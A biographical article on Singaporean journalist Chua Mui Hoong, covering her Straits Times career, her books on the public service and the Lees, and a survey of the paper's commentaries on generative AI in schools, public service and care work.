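# Chua Mui Hoong: her career at The Straits Times, her books and her writing on AI

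## Education and rise to Opinion editor, 1991 to 2020

Chua Mui Hoong is a Singaporean journalist who made her career at The Straits Times, Singapore's main English-language daily newspaper. She joined the paper as a political reporter in January 1991, ran its Opinion pages from 2011 to 2020, and then became an associate editor, a senior editorial title. She also wrote several books on Singapore's public service and politics during her career. The Opinion pages, which are separate from the news reports, carry columns by the paper's staff and commentaries by outside writers. Running them would be an important job anywhere, but it matters more in Singapore because one newspaper long dominated English-language news and the government has extensive powers over the press. For about nine years, professors, former MPs and other outside writers who wanted to publish an argument in the paper dealt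 with Chua or her desk.

### The newspaper and its limits

The Straits Times dates from 1845. Throughout Chua's years as a reporter and as Opinion editor, it belonged to Singapore Press Holdings (SPH), a listed company. The front page of The Straits Times (2011) for 1 August carried the company's name and a permit number from the information ministry, because newspapers need a government permit to publish in Singapore. After Chua had left the Opinion post, SPH transferred its media titles to a non-profit entity, SPH Media Trust, which could seek money from more diverse sources, as Cherian George noted in the South China Morning Post.

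Besides the formal permit, the arrangement has an informal side, which Cheong Yip Seng, the paper's editor-in-chief from 1987 to 2006, described to a National Library podcast in BiblioAsia's *Negotiating OB Markers When Running the Straits Times* (2025). Lee Kuan Yew, prime minister until 1990, believed that to govern Singapore he needed control of the treasury, the army and the media. He rejected the idea of the press as a fourth estate because voters had given editors no mandate. That view led to Cheong's promotion. Lee thought the paper had played down anger in Malaysia over the Israeli president's visit to Singapore, and he insisted on a new editor.

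Editors worked daily with "OB markers" (out-of-bounds markers), Singapore's term for the unwritten limits on what people may say publicly about politics, race and religion. Because the limits were unwritten, an editor often learned where one lay by crossing it. Even when every fact in the paper was right, the size of a headline could cause trouble. Cheong's example comes from 1977, before he was in charge. Lee had just agreed with President Marcos of the Philippines to cut tariffs between their countries. At about the same time, a man with a stolen army rifle took hostages in Singapore, in a siege that lasted 72 hours. The editor put both stories on the front page but gave the hostages the bigger display. Lee objected that the layout would make the agreement look unimportant to Singapore's neighbours. Cheong said he would have given the two stories equal prominence.

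He also said that editors had bargaining power, because a newspaper that nobody believed was no use to the government and talented journalists would leave one that printed only the establishment's opinion. So he took what he called a pro-establishment stance and kept some room for other voices. He recalled that Lee had once or twice wanted an editor removed but dropped the matter when Cheong resisted.

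Cheong was describing his own record nearly twenty years after he left, but articles from the time support some of his account. In the weekly overseas edition of The Straits Times (1995) for 9 September, the political desk wrote about two thousand words on whether opposition-held constituencies lost out on government money for community improvements. In the comment pages, Raymond Lim argued that politics should not be left to politicians, and complained that the government had given few positive signals on the matter. These mild criticisms appeared in the middle of Cheong's tenure. Chua, who worked under him for her first fifteen years at the paper, wrote three of the articles in that issue.

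### Reporter and writer, 1991 to 2011

The fullest official summary of Chua's early career is a stock-exchange notice that the transport company SBS Transit had to file when it made her a director. The notice, *Change* (2019), lists an Overseas Merit Scholarship from the Singapore government, a Bachelor of Arts with honours in English literature from Cambridge University, and a Master in Public Administration from Harvard's Kennedy School of Government. It also records that she joined The Straits Times as a political reporter in January 1991.

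The scholarship is a state award for study abroad. At a talk in November 2018, Chua spoke of growing up as the daughter of low-income hawkers (sellers of cheap cooked food), as Sambanthan (2018) reported in *A Recap* for the women's organisation AWARE. She mentioned her background to explain why the gap between "ordinary" Singaporeans and the elite troubled her as a columnist.

SBS Transit gave no years for either degree. It listed her age as 50 in April 2019, so she was 21 or 22 when she joined the paper. The public record does not show whether she went to Harvard before joining or took time out later.

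Her posts over the next twenty years are also hard to trace, but the September 1995 issue shows some of her work after four years as a political reporter. All three of her articles concern public housing, a highly political subject in Singapore because most of the population lives in flats built by the state's Housing Board. On page 2 she reported a plan to turn the town centre of Toa Payoh, an older housing estate, into a commercial hub within five years, with a $700 million complex. On the back page she covered Lim Hng Kiang, the National Development Minister, explaining why the board had to knock down old blocks and build new ones. In Insight, the political desk's section for longer articles, she questioned a property consultant about a run of changes to the housing programmes, including grants to help young couples set up home sooner. She was thus both reporting government announcements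 and questioning someone outside government about them, though a single issue cannot show how typical that mix was.

There is little record of her career from then until 2010, apart from a book on how Singapore dealt with the SARS epidemic. In May 2010 the government published her history of the public service, which includes the ministries, statutory boards and other state agencies. She had spent a year and a half on the book while still writing for the paper. The Public Service Division's press release, *Launch of "Pioneers Once More"* (2010), describes her as a senior writer at The Straits Times. *Chronicling 50 Golden Years*, in the public service's magazine Challenge, calls her a senior journalist and credits her with a 19-year career covering politics and public policy.

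Counting back the magazine's nineteen years from 2010 gives 1991, which matches the stock-exchange notice. Neither title shows when she moved from reporting news to writing columns, or whether she ran a desk or edited other people's work before 2011.

### Opinion editor, 2011 to 2020

Janadas Devan, who had been editing the paper's op-ed pages, became director of the Institute of Policy Studies, a Singapore think-tank, on 1 July 2011. The Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy, the institute's parent body, announced the move in *New Director for Institute of Policy Studies* (2011). SBS Transit later gave 2011 as the year Chua became Opinion editor. The dates are consistent with a direct handover, but the School did not name Janadas's successor at the paper and SBS Transit gave no month.

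She soon had a new boss as well. In November 2011 SPH announced that Warren Fernandez, a former deputy editor, would return in February to replace Han Fook Kwang as the paper's editor, according to Campaign Asia's *SPH's Han named managing editor; Fernandez to return* (2011).

The paper's position had changed too since she was a young reporter. Cheong put its peak sales at more than 400,000 copies a day, and said that social media had since taken much of its advertising and influence. Cherian George, a media scholar who was writing for The Straits Times in 1995, argues in *Cracks in a national institution* (2026) that as social media grew in importance, the government under Lee Hsien Loong, prime minister from 2004 to 2024, became less invested in a credible national newspaper than his predecessors had been. Cheong says his main leverage was the government's need for a paper people believed.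 If George is right, that leverage had weakened by the time Chua took over the Opinion pages.

SBS Transit's notice states only that Chua was responsible for the Opinion pages. An Opinion editor commissions pieces, chooses among submissions, edits them and usually writes as well. Lydia Lim, an associate Opinion editor at the paper, edited the pages and wrote a column in the Sunday edition, according to a conference biography, WAN-IFRA's *Lydia Lim*. Chua also did both. The front page of The Straits Times for 9 December 2012 advertised her column urging readers to make space for foreign workers. Six years later, the notice for a book launch, the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy's *Singapore, Disrupted*, introduced her as "political columnist and Opinion editor".

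In a column of 12 April 2015, *Why professors should write newspaper commentaries, according to two academics*, Chua (2015) asked why busy scholars spend hours writing for a newspaper. She wrote that she dealt with them directly and knew how hard some of them worked on their drafts. To answer the question, she drew on an article by Asit Biswas, a water policy expert at the National University of Singapore, and Julian Kirchherr, a researcher at Oxford. They estimated that no more than ten people read the average journal paper all the way through, and said that the highest-impact journal in the water field had four subscribers in all of India. Chua compared this with The Straits Times's readership of about 1.1 million, though she granted that not all of those readers read serious opinion articles.

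Her example of a success was a commentary by Calvin Cheng, a former Nominated MP (an appointed, unelected member of Parliament). Lee Kuan Yew had died on 23 March 2015, and Western critics were writing that he had traded civil liberties for prosperity. Cheng's rebuttal went online at half past midnight on 27 March. By the time Chua wrote, Facebook users had shared it 65,900 times from the paper's website.

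The column shows that Chua wanted expert writers, good prose and "a strong point of view", and that she watched the online numbers. She presumed from the 65,900 shares that about as many people had read the piece and liked it. But Biswas and Kirchherr, in the passage she quoted, warn that scholars often cite papers they have not read, and people also share articles on Facebook without reading them. She maintained that commentaries make a difference to policy, but gave no example. To her credit, she told readers that, as Opinion editor, she had a vested interest in the conclusion.

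Cheng's piece defended the country's founding prime minister, but Chua's own columns did not always take the government's side. In October 2019 she warned the next generation of leaders in the People's Action Party (PAP), which has governed Singapore since 1959, against a "politics of dominance". She was disturbed that the education minister, Ong Ye Kung, had quoted a few lines by the playwright and poet Alfian Sa'at in a way that made Alfian look disloyal. As a former literature student, she also objected to Ong's reading of the poetry, according to The Online Citizen's *ST Editor warns PAP 4G leaders*.

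The Online Citizen, a news site often critical of the government, was not usually so warm about her. Four years later, The Online Citizen (2023) described The Straits Times as state media and Chua as a steadfast advocate of the PAP, notably on public housing and the goods and services tax. Both descriptions can be fair, because a columnist may back a government's main policies and still object when a minister bullies a poet. Cheong's account suggests that the paper had long had room for that sort of writer. The pages she edited are much harder to judge, because in 2015 she explained what she was looking for but not what she turned down, and rejected commentaries do not appear in the paper.

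SBS Transit's 2020 annual report is inconsistent about whether she had left the post of Opinion editor. In the biographies, under *Board of Directors*, the company called her associate editor of The Straits Times and gave her years as Opinion editor as 2011 to 2020. Fifty pages later, in a table headed *Directors' Particulars*, it listed "Opinion Editor of the Straits Times" among her present commitments and left the column for past ones empty.

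The biography is the better guide because it gives explicit dates, whereas the table gives a date (31 December 2020) only for directorships and none for jobs. The table also includes a change in another director's role on 1 March 2021, so someone had revised it by then, most likely without updating her entry. There is a slight chance that she stayed in the post until the last days of December. Either way, she moved in 2020, but SBS Transit did not give the month.

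### Outside directorships

Chua sat on three boards outside the newsroom, all of which overlapped with her time as Opinion editor. They included Straits Times Press, SPH's book-publishing subsidiary, which had co-published her history of the public service, and the Agri-Food and Veterinary Authority, the state agency that oversaw food safety and animal health until it closed in 2019. She served on the authority's audit and risk committee.

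The exact dates of both posts are missing. SBS Transit's 2020 table lists them as past posts that she held at some point after the start of 2016. The April 2019 notice covers the previous five years but mentions only Straits Times Press, without giving a reason.

Her appointment to the board of SBS Transit, a listed company, is better documented. She became an independent non-executive director on 26 April 2019, so she had no management role and no ties to the company that might affect her judgement. It was her first seat on a listed company's board, and SBS Transit promised to send her on the training that the exchange requires of first-time directors. She joined the audit and risk committee and the service quality committee, and won re-election on 21 May 2020.

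SBS Transit runs buses and trains, which are a frequent topic in Singapore's letters and opinion pages. Chua was both a director of the company and the editor in charge of commentary at the national newspaper for between eight and twenty months, depending on when in 2020 she changed jobs. The company declared no conflict of interest when it appointed her. Its filings do not cover how the paper handled commentaries on public transport in that time, which would have been a matter for SPH. She left the board on 25 April 2024, one day short of five years after she joined, according to Zonebourse's investor profile *Mui Hoong Chua*.

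## Books on Singapore's public service and politics

Chua wrote, co-wrote or edited at least six books between 2004 and 2026, and they vary considerably in how much they show of her own opinions. State agencies commissioned the first two and gave her access to officials. For the next two, she joined teams from The Straits Times that interviewed Lee Kuan Yew and recorded his views. *Singapore, Disrupted* (2018) is the only one that consists entirely of her own essays and columns, so it is the best guide to her opinions. In 2026 she co-edited a volume of essays on the premiership of Lee's son.

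### The SARS epidemic, 2004

A young woman who had caught SARS (severe acute respiratory syndrome), then a new lung disease, on holiday brought it to Singapore in February 2003. According to the National Library Board (2009), 238 people there fell ill and 33 of them died. Goh Chok Tong, the prime minister, called the epidemic a "defining moment" for the country. In *SARS from the Trenches*, two infectious disease physicians, Tambyah and Lee, were surprised that so small an outbreak had affected people so strongly. They pointed out that financial crises had also emptied the airport and the hotels, but nobody had called those defining moments.

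The title of Chua's book *A Defining Moment: How Singapore Beat SARS* repeats Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong's phrase. The information ministry commissioned the book and the Institute of Policy Studies published it. The National Archives of Singapore's *Prime Minister Goh Chok Tong at Launch* (2004) records that Goh was guest of honour at the launch on 22 July 2004, when Chua was a senior correspondent. The ministry held the copyright in her text, according to *Courage in a crisis*, an extract adapted for the children's newspaper What's Up.

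The extract is about Tan Tock Seng Hospital, which admitted the first patient and became the centre of the outbreak. Widarni Khanip, a 22-year-old assistant nurse, volunteered to staff a new SARS ward and spent the epidemic feeding and washing patients. Dessmon Tai was a doctor whose wife wanted him to resign. He told her that a soldier cannot take off his uniform when war breaks out. Chua tells the story as a war that ordinary people helped to win. In her last chapter, she ranks Singapore's response second only to Vietnam's.

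Some readers distrusted the book because of who had commissioned it. Tommy Koh, the diplomat whose institute published it, had agreed to the project on condition that the author have access to all the relevant people and that the book be "intellectually honest". Three days after the launch, an anonymous blogger mocked that condition in *The War on Intellectual Honesty* (2004). Ministers had written the forewords, the launch fell two weeks before National Day, and the blogger thought Chua's columns mostly defended the ruling party. These are fair grounds for suspicion, but the blogger did not discuss any passage Chua had written.

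A reviewer writing as "The Hobbit" in the Singapore Medical Association's newsletter, SMA News (2004), praised the book's personal stories but made a more damaging complaint. Chua had not explained why the health ministry let other hospitals take in former patients of Tan Tock Seng, although she had access to the records and minutes of the ministry's SARS task force. The ministry had first opposed the idea, then changed its mind despite the advice of some hospital administrators, and the reviewer thought the consequences were dire for the whole country. The book mentions the decision four times. Chua called it a bad one and also blamed Singapore General Hospital for complacency.

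The reviewer also found that Chua gave little space to the shortage of protective masks or to the family doctors who saw feverish patients every day without knowing which of them had SARS. The reviewer concluded that the book "consistently tries too hard to be too correct". Chua did record one ministry's mistake in a book that another ministry had paid for, which readers of the blogger's account would not expect. But the main advantage of an official commission is access to the people who made the decisions, and she did not use it to explain the reasons for the worst decision of the epidemic.

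### A history of the public service, 2010

Her second commission was *Pioneers Once More: The Singapore Public Service 1959–2009*, for the Public Service Division, the part of the Prime Minister's Office that manages the civil service. The division published the book jointly with Straits Times Press. According to the division, Lim Soo Hoon, its permanent secretary and most senior official, wanted to remind about 124,000 officers in 15 ministries and more than 50 statutory boards that they belonged to one service. Officials from the division and the Civil Service College helped with the research, and Ken Kwek, a former Straits Times journalist, did some of the interviews.

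Chua's fiftieth-anniversary book describes steady adaptation, with a theme for each decade that she chose after talking to senior officers. In the 1960s the country's survival was in doubt and officials had to be enterprising and street-smart. Industrialisation in the 1970s called for more systematic methods. The booms and busts of the 1980s led to soul-searching and quick modernisation. The 1990s brought a drive for better service, and in the 2000s officials learned to manage risk and prepare for surprises.

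She told Challenge that after the project she no longer thought public service jobs were dull and deskbound. Her example was Peter Ho, then head of the civil service. As a young commanding officer in the 1970s, he had orders to stop Vietnamese refugees from landing in Singapore. Many had suffered terribly at sea, and this upset the young conscripts under him, so he eventually gave the work to older men. Ho's account is open about how the policy affected the people who enforced it. A refugee would have told it differently, but Lim described the book as the story of the service "through the eyes of the many officers" who had shaped it.

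*Pioneers Once More* suggests that Chua respected senior officials and was comfortable working with them. The book is poor evidence of her views on any particular policy, since the division chose the subject and supplied many of the researchers.

### Two books with Lee Kuan Yew, 2011 and 2013

*Lee Kuan Yew: Hard Truths to Keep Singapore Going* presents Lee's own opinions. He gave 16 interviews, totalling 32 hours, to seven Straits Times journalists between December 2008 and October 2009, the Singapore Management University reported before the launch (SMU, 2011). According to the publisher's description at Epigram Bookshop, a Singapore bookseller, Lee believed in strong government, in "genes as destiny" and in putting economics before freedoms.

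Han Fook Kwang, then editor of The Straits Times, led the team behind *Lee Kuan Yew* (2011) and is the only journalist named in the library catalogue's entry for the book. Chua was also on the team, but there is no public record of which questions or chapters were hers. The journalists evidently argued with Lee in the interviews. Rachel Chang wrote in The Straits Times in 2013 that he enjoyed the back-and-forth and could keep it up for more than two hours. However, the journalists' hard questions are weak evidence of what they themselves believed.

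Less than a year after *Hard Truths* came out, Lee sent Han a draft chapter on foreign affairs. Han put together a smaller group that included Chua, by then Opinion editor, according to Goh's *Unvarnished account, minus some rough edges* (2013). The result was *One Man's View of the World* (2013), also from Straits Times Press. Lee is the author, and the journalists did the interviews, research and editing. Each chapter gives his views on a country or region, followed by extracts from the interviews. His underlying argument is that a society's people, culture and history determine how it develops, and that current events change less than they seem to.

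The team had an early test of that idea in July 2013, when the Egyptian army removed Mohamed Morsi, the elected president, the night before the manuscript was due at the printers. Lee had written that Arab countries experimenting with one man, one vote would go back to rule by one man or one clique. The journalists met, reread the chapter and left it unchanged, because they thought events had proved him right.

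Chua's own comments at the time were about Lee's mood. He disagreed with some of the changes since the 2011 general election, including the cut in ministers' pay and the public's wish for a two-party system, but she recalled "resignation and acceptance" where he had once shown an iron will. Her comments don't show whether she agreed with him about either change.

### Singapore, Disrupted, 2018

Five years later Chua published *Singapore, Disrupted: Puncturing Myths, Defining the Future*, a 328-page paperback that mixes her new essays with her columns from the newspaper. Straits Times Press, whose board she sat on at some point in those years, published the book. It has sections on the class divide, disruption in a "brave new world", politics and the legacy of Lee Kuan Yew, the last titled "Chronicles from the Court of Lee".

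Chua used "disruption" more broadly than its usual business sense of a new technology overturning an industry. The description that the Lee Kuan Yew School of Public Policy circulated for the book's launch on 27 August 2018 lists technologies that displace jobs, a widening gap between "the 'best' and the rest", and members of the establishment who were breaking ranks. She complained that change was alarmingly fast in some places and too slow "in the areas that truly matter", and argued that Singapore needed a new order.

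Technology features heavily in the book, mainly as a threat to jobs and local firms. According to the review in Asia Media's *Singapore*, Chua worried that Singapore's business owners had kept "habits of the 1990s", competing with one another at home while Amazon and Alibaba moved into their market. She wanted them to share expertise instead. For workers, she wanted a stronger safety net. In her column of 26 February 2017, *Future economy needs future-ready social safety net*, she admitted that as a consumer she loved Uber, Airbnb and restaurants where she could order from an iPad. But she could also imagine losing her own job, and she argued that a country preparing for constant upheaval at work also had to look after its citizens' well-being.

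Her argument about inequality starts from meritocracy, the principle that rewards should go to ability and effort, which Singapore treats as a founding ideal. At a talk on the book in November 2018, Chua said that the ideal had acquired a moral judgement. If success proves that someone worked hard, then failure suggests laziness, and people stop looking for other causes. Sambanthan reports that she gave school admissions as an example, since some schools favour the children of former pupils, or pupils from affiliated schools. The education ministry allows those preferences, so this was a direct criticism of government policy.

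According to the Asia Media reviewer, Chua also objected to what the country's "academic aristocracy" receives. She accepted that a poor child who did well in exams could still rise in Singapore, but she wanted rewards spread more evenly so that people who did badly at school could have a good life as well. Fairer admissions would not achieve that, because even a perfectly fair contest can leave the losers with very little. It would take higher wages for the lowest paid or more redistribution, and neither Sambanthan nor the reviewer reports how far Chua was willing to go.

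Her main idea about politics was "elite fragmentation". She thought that since 2011 people from the establishment had become much more willing to challenge long-held policies in public. Her example at the talk was Tommy Koh, still an ambassador-at-large, who had recently urged the repeal of Section 377A, the law that made sex between men a crime. A year earlier, in *Singapore has entered the "Age of Contestation"*, Karim Raslan (2017), a columnist and a friend of hers, had credited her with the title's quoted phrase for the country's sharper public debate. He thought the contest had peaked with the quarrel among Lee Kuan Yew's children over what their father had wanted done with his house at 38 Oxley Road.

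Cherian George, by contrast, saw the same establishment as extraordinarily united. In *Singapore, Incomplete*, he treats the family feud as an exception. He writes in the chapter on elite cohesion that departments did not leak against one another and that only "a handful" of former government people had joined the opposition. The two views can be reconciled, since Chua was comparing Singapore with its own past and George was comparing it with what is normal elsewhere. Even so, George's evidence makes "fragmentation" look like too strong a word for a few prominent people speaking their minds.

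They also disagreed about whether a split would be bad. George was worried by the lack of internal debate behind the government's 2013 plan for a population of up to 6.9 million. Chua told her audience that Singapore should stop wallowing in "an increasingly toxic brew of elite fragmentation and fraying consensus" and find a bold vision. She wanted the government to listen to younger people and drop old methods of leadership, but still hoped leaders and citizens would end up agreeing. Someone further from the establishment might have seen Koh's dissent as a healthy sign.

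In the chapters on the Lees, Chua took up the Oxley Road dispute, which many columnists would have avoided. But the Asia Media reviewer, an anonymous staff member born in Southeast Asia, noticed her high regard for the family and the personal memories she included. The reviewer called her a "respectful commentator" whose candour would still shock many Singaporeans. The Online Citizen's label of PAP advocate fits her loyalty to the system as a whole better than it fits her views on school admissions and safety nets.

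The book took third prize in the adult category of the Popular bookshop chain's 2018 readers' awards, according to Epigram Bookshop. In *The best books on Singapore*, a July 2019 interview with Roell, the Singaporean novelist Sharlene Teo, author of *Ponti*, chose it as one of five books for understanding the country. Teo had lived abroad for almost 13 years and found it "very, very illuminating" as a collection of the debates that Singaporeans were having. She recommended it for its range and did not say whether she agreed with Chua. She also chose *This Is What Inequality Looks Like*, by the sociologist Teo You Yenn, and praised its detailed case studies of people on low incomes, a kind of evidence that a collection of newspaper columns has less room for.

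### Lee Hsien Loong and Singapore, 2026

Chua returned to social policy in *Lee Hsien Loong and Singapore*, a collection of 23 essays on Lee's time as prime minister. She edited it with Gillian Koh of the Institute of Policy Studies and Terence Ho of the Singapore University of Social Sciences. World Scientific published it, and the institute scheduled the launch for 8 September 2026.

In the Institute of Policy Studies' *New Book Examines Lee Hsien Loong's Two Decades as Prime Minister* (2026), Koh said the book was "not a tribute volume". The contents partly support her. George wrote the chapter on tighter media regulation, and Han titled his chapter "Opening Up Political Space in Singapore: Slowly, Slowly", but several contributors are current or former ambassadors, and one ran the central bank.

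Chua's own chapter is titled "Social Policy: From a Minimalist to a Protective Welfare State". She said the book as a whole traced how policies had reshaped Singapore, "softening its hard-driving capitalistic edges". In her February 2017 column on the safety net, more than twelve years after Lee became prime minister, she was still asking for more protection.

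## Associate editor, columnist and generative AI in the Opinion pages, 2020 to 2026

Chua stayed on the staff of The Straits Times for about four years after she stopped running the Opinion pages, then became a freelance columnist in 2024. ChatGPT came out on 30 November 2022, about two years after she left the pages, so other editors were running them when contributors took up generative AI, software that produces text, images or other content on request.

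### From associate editor to freelance columnist

Her new title does not show what she did at the paper besides write columns. She still wrote about public housing, which she had covered as a young reporter. In November 2022 she argued that new Housing Board flats were affordable compared with homes in many other Asian cities, according to The Online Citizen. She wrote that most first-time buyers spent less than a quarter of their income on loan repayments, and usually paid them from the Central Provident Fund, Singapore's compulsory savings scheme. She also compared price-to-income ratios, meaning the price of a home divided by a household's yearly income. The ratio was 4.5 for Housing Board flats, and she calculated 6.8 for a new four-room flat. Private homes in Hong Kong, Beijing and Tokyo had higher ratios.

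Foong Swee Fong, a vocal critic, replied that Chua had left out cities with lower ratios than Singapore's. He added that the ratio in Demographia's international comparison of housing markets had risen from 4.6 in 2019 to 5.8 in 2021. Foong was right about the comparison, since almost any city looks cheap next to Hong Kong. Chua's figure for repayments is harder to dismiss because it measures what buyers pay each month, although it leaves out anyone who could not afford to buy.

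She moved to Perth, Western Australia, in June 2023. On 22 September, when she was still an associate editor and had also become a senior columnist, she asked in print whether a Singaporean journalist could write about Singapore from abroad. Her "hopeful answer" was yes, because social media kept her in touch with people at home and distance might help her see more clearly. But she admitted that she could lose her feel for Singapore.

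In the same column, Chua discussed Singapore's ban on dual citizenship and the usual reasons for it, including divided loyalties and military service. She suggested allowing dual citizenship only for people with at least one Singaporean parent. That might reassure people who worry about national identity, but it would do less to address concerns about military service, because a young man with a second passport would still find it easier to avoid being called up.

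She left the staff the following year, though the month is unclear. In her column of 28 December, *It Was a Year of Change*, Chua (2024) wrote that she had gone from full-time journalism to a freelance role "writing once a week". She said that work had been the centre of her life for too many years and was now one part of it.

By March 2025 she was training to work in pastoral care, which is emotional and spiritual support for patients, their families and staff. In *Adventures of a 56-year-old intern*, Chua (2025) described a part-time course that placed her with a healthcare organisation for one or two days a week. Writing, editing or training other editors would have been the natural choice, but she had no contacts in Australia and judged that her commercial value had dropped from "quite high" in Singapore to "negligible". By July 2026, her Straits Times author page, *Chua Mui Hoong*, described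 her as a pastoral care counsellor based in Perth and a former Opinion editor.

Her columns of 2025 and 2026 are mostly about how to live, and rarely about politics. She wrote about swimming in the ocean after learning in Singapore's safe pools, about the pleasure of mentoring, and about spending her savings after years as a "super-saver". In *I don’t hide my ‘old’ age, but I refuse to be defined*, published on 4 July 2026, Chua (2026) described her first wilderness camping trip, at 57. Beforehand she had listed everything that might go wrong, from snakes to a collapsing tent, until she began to laugh. Then she got fitter and practised with a loaded pack to reduce the risks she could control. She concluded that age is "a mindset", though a trip like hers also requires good health. She still wrote about Singapore when she thought its habits needed changing, as in a column on litter about people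 who were used to paying others to clean up after them. Her author page lists only seven columns after one that she wrote before Australia's new aged-care law took effect in November 2025, so she had gone from a column a week to less than one a month.

### The Opinion pages after Chua

Grace Ho was Opinion editor by August 2022, according to *PSLE is coming, and I refuse to take no-pay leave* (2022), Nanyang Technological University's summary of a commentary she wrote. Lin Suling held the post by 2026. She had been a civil servant at the defence and finance ministries and then the founding editor of the commentary section at CNA, a Singapore broadcaster, according to her Straits Times biography, *Lin Suling*. Her colleagues on the desk included a deputy editor, Mubin Saadat, and an assistant editor, Lianne Chia (The Straits Times, *Lianne Chia*). It is not clear when Ho took over, whether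 she followed Chua directly or when Lin replaced her.

There is no evidence that Chua commissioned or edited any of the paper's commentaries on AI. But she was a senior colleague of these editors for well over a year after ChatGPT appeared, and she may have talked to them about it.

Her own opinion of generative AI is also unknown. None of the ten latest columns on her author page in July 2026 has a headline about AI, but they were all published after her internship piece of March 2025. They therefore don't cover the period between ChatGPT's release and her departure from the staff, when she was writing more often. Her worries about technology and jobs in *Singapore, Disrupted* don't show her view of generative AI either, because she published the book four years before ChatGPT and was writing about online retailers and automation.

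### Cheating, mistakes and disclosure, 2022 and 2023

The Straits Times published *Lessons in critical thinking on the rise of AI* on 5 October 2022, eight weeks before ChatGPT's release.

Schools were the first big worry after ChatGPT's release. On 2 January 2023, The Straits Times published *AI chatbot poses new challenge to school in plagiarism* (2023) in its news pages. For another Straits Times report on the problem, *Teachers v ChatGPT*, journalists tried the chatbot on schoolwork. It could handle questions from the General Paper, an essay exam that students take before university, write computer code and solve maths problems from past papers. Mark Cenite, who teaches media law at Nanyang Technological University, had asked it for an essay in Shakespearean verse on both sides of the death penalty debate. He said it immediately produced the usual arguments, with an introduction and a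 conclusion. This explains the alarm, since most school essays can earn a respectable mark by arranging the usual arguments clearly.

Cenite soon wrote his own commentary. The Straits Times had reported that ChatGPT did very badly on questions from the Primary School Leaving Examination (PSLE), which Singaporean children sit at about 12, and he suspected that many office workers were relieved. In *Why ChatGPT failed PSLE miserably but passed prestigious law exams*, Cenite (2023) called it foolish to dismiss the chatbot as a toy because of its factual and logical errors. He wanted people to learn a new kind of digital literacy and thought they should be trusted to experiment.

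His commentary appeared on 14 March, and events supported it almost immediately. OpenAI, the company behind ChatGPT, introduced a new version, GPT-4, in mid-March. By 10 April, another Straits Times commentary, *Ban ChatGPT in schools?* (2023), had reported that GPT-4 responded to images and had passed the bar exam.

The April commentary favoured letting teachers and students use the chatbot. Some plagiarism detectors did not work on its answers because it wrote new sentences instead of copying existing ones. This weakens the case for a ban, since a school cannot easily enforce one on homework if it cannot tell who wrote it. Cheating remains a problem, though, and a teacher who encourages pupils to use a chatbot still has to find out what they can do without it.

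The discussion had already included fears about jobs. One teacher had asked ChatGPT for a lesson plan, found it detailed and useful, and wondered whether AI could soon teach current affairs to her students.

Lim Sun Sun, a professor of communication and technology at Singapore Management University (SMU), was more concerned about readers. Websites often make visitors prove they are human, for instance by typing distorted letters, but AI faced no comparable requirement to identify itself to people. In *Human or bot?*, published in the paper on 7 February, Lim (2023) pointed out that bots had already posted mistakes on trusted news sites. She expected a flood of machine-written text, much of it "riddled with inaccuracies or falsehoods", and called for greater transparency.

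A label would help an honest publisher's readers decide how carefully to check what they read. It would do little about people who spread falsehoods on purpose, because they have the least reason to use one. Lim's argument also relies heavily on the chatbots' mistakes. If machine-written text became as accurate as a good reporter's, supporters of labels would need another reason for them.

On 6 July 2023, The Straits Times' Opinion pages ran *ChatGPT will be a tricky puzzle piece in public service*, by Jason Grant Allen and Ong Li Min of SMU's Centre for AI and Data Governance. According to a summary by SMU (2023), they cited cases of flawed answers from the chatbot and argued that government offices needed safeguards, including people to check its output, because accountability and legitimacy matter most in the public service.

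Their argument would hold even if the chatbot became much more accurate, because a citizen who loses a benefit is entitled to an explanation from an official who can answer for the decision. The human check is the weaker part of the proposal. An official with a hundred letters to approve in a morning may sign whatever the machine has drafted, and would then be responsible for the decision in name only.

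On 1 December 2023, The Straits Times marked ChatGPT's anniversary with *Happy birthday, ChatGPT*. The headline also said that the family had grown and "we should get to know it better".

### Care, work and human worth, 2025 and 2026

By 2025 several contributors were asking what would be left for people to do. In *What AI can’t replace* (2025), published in The Straits Times on 1 July, Chee Yeow Meng argued that AI was changing what counts as "smart" or "skilled", and that this affected people's identity and sense of purpose as well as their jobs. He wanted a broader idea of education that valued human qualities. Nine days later the paper published *In the age of AI, it’s our human traits that will help* (2025), by Carol Soon of the National University of Singapore.

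The list of things that AI cannot replace keeps getting shorter. Empathy was often suggested as one of them, but another commentary in The Straits Times reported findings that cast doubt on that. In one study, raters gave chatbots' replies significantly higher marks than human replies for both empathy and quality. In another, six AI models took five standard tests of emotional intelligence and got 81 per cent of the answers right on average, against 56 per cent for humans.

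The commentary urged readers to pause before concluding that AI was more empathic than people. Caution is warranted because the human average came from the studies that originally validated the tests, so the models and the people did not take them side by side. Someone can also know the right answer to a question about another person's grief without caring about that person. Still, the findings rule out the simple claim that machines are bad at answering such questions. Anyone who wants to keep care work for humans has to explain why it matters who does the caring.

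Yow Wei Quin, a psychologist at the Singapore University of Technology and Design, was excited about using AI to help children learn and to keep older people mentally active. But in *The one role AI shouldn't replace*, published on 24 September, Yow (2025) argued that AI had limits in human connection, however smart it became, and that people had to know they were dealing with a machine if they were to preserve real relationships. Lim had wanted readers to know about the machine because it might be wrong, and Yow's argument adds a reason for disclosure that applies even when everything the machine says is right.

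Disclosure stops people from being fooled, but a lonely person may know that a chatbot is a machine and still prefer it. Disclosure also does not give that person anyone else to talk to, and providing someone takes staff and money. Chua had by then begun training for this kind of work.

Five days after Yow's piece, Ng Kok Pin and Philip Yap discussed the subject in relation to dementia in an essay for The Straits Times. They thought modern society had come to treat intellect, individuality and self-actualisation as the marks of a person's dignity, at the expense of culture, religion and community. In their view, this made it easy to mistake a fluent machine for something human. It was also unjust to people with dementia, who remain fully human even as they lose some of their intellect and speech. Ng and Yap did not object to using AI to improve dementia care.

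Ng and Yap's argument is stronger than a list of human skills, because a new model passing another test would not refute it. But it proves less about AI than they wanted. People with dementia show that someone can be fully a person without a sharp intellect. They do not show that a sharp intellect could never be enough, which Ng and Yap needed when they wrote that AI's "glib words will never be enough to make it human", though most readers would accept that claim.

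The poet Gwee Li Sui wrote about the history of the same confusion in The Straits Times on 6 December 2025. He recalled that the phrase "artificial intelligence" once sounded like a contradiction, because people assumed that only a being that could feel could be intelligent. That changed in the mid-twentieth century, when researchers asked whether they could break the workings of the brain into steps for a machine to carry out. The mathematician Alan Turing proposed a test of whether a machine could show convincingly humanlike thought, and called it the Imitation Game. Gwee's history helps to explain why Ng and Yap had to insist that an intelligent machine need not be conscious. Earlier generations had no need for that distinction because they assumed that intelligence required feeling.

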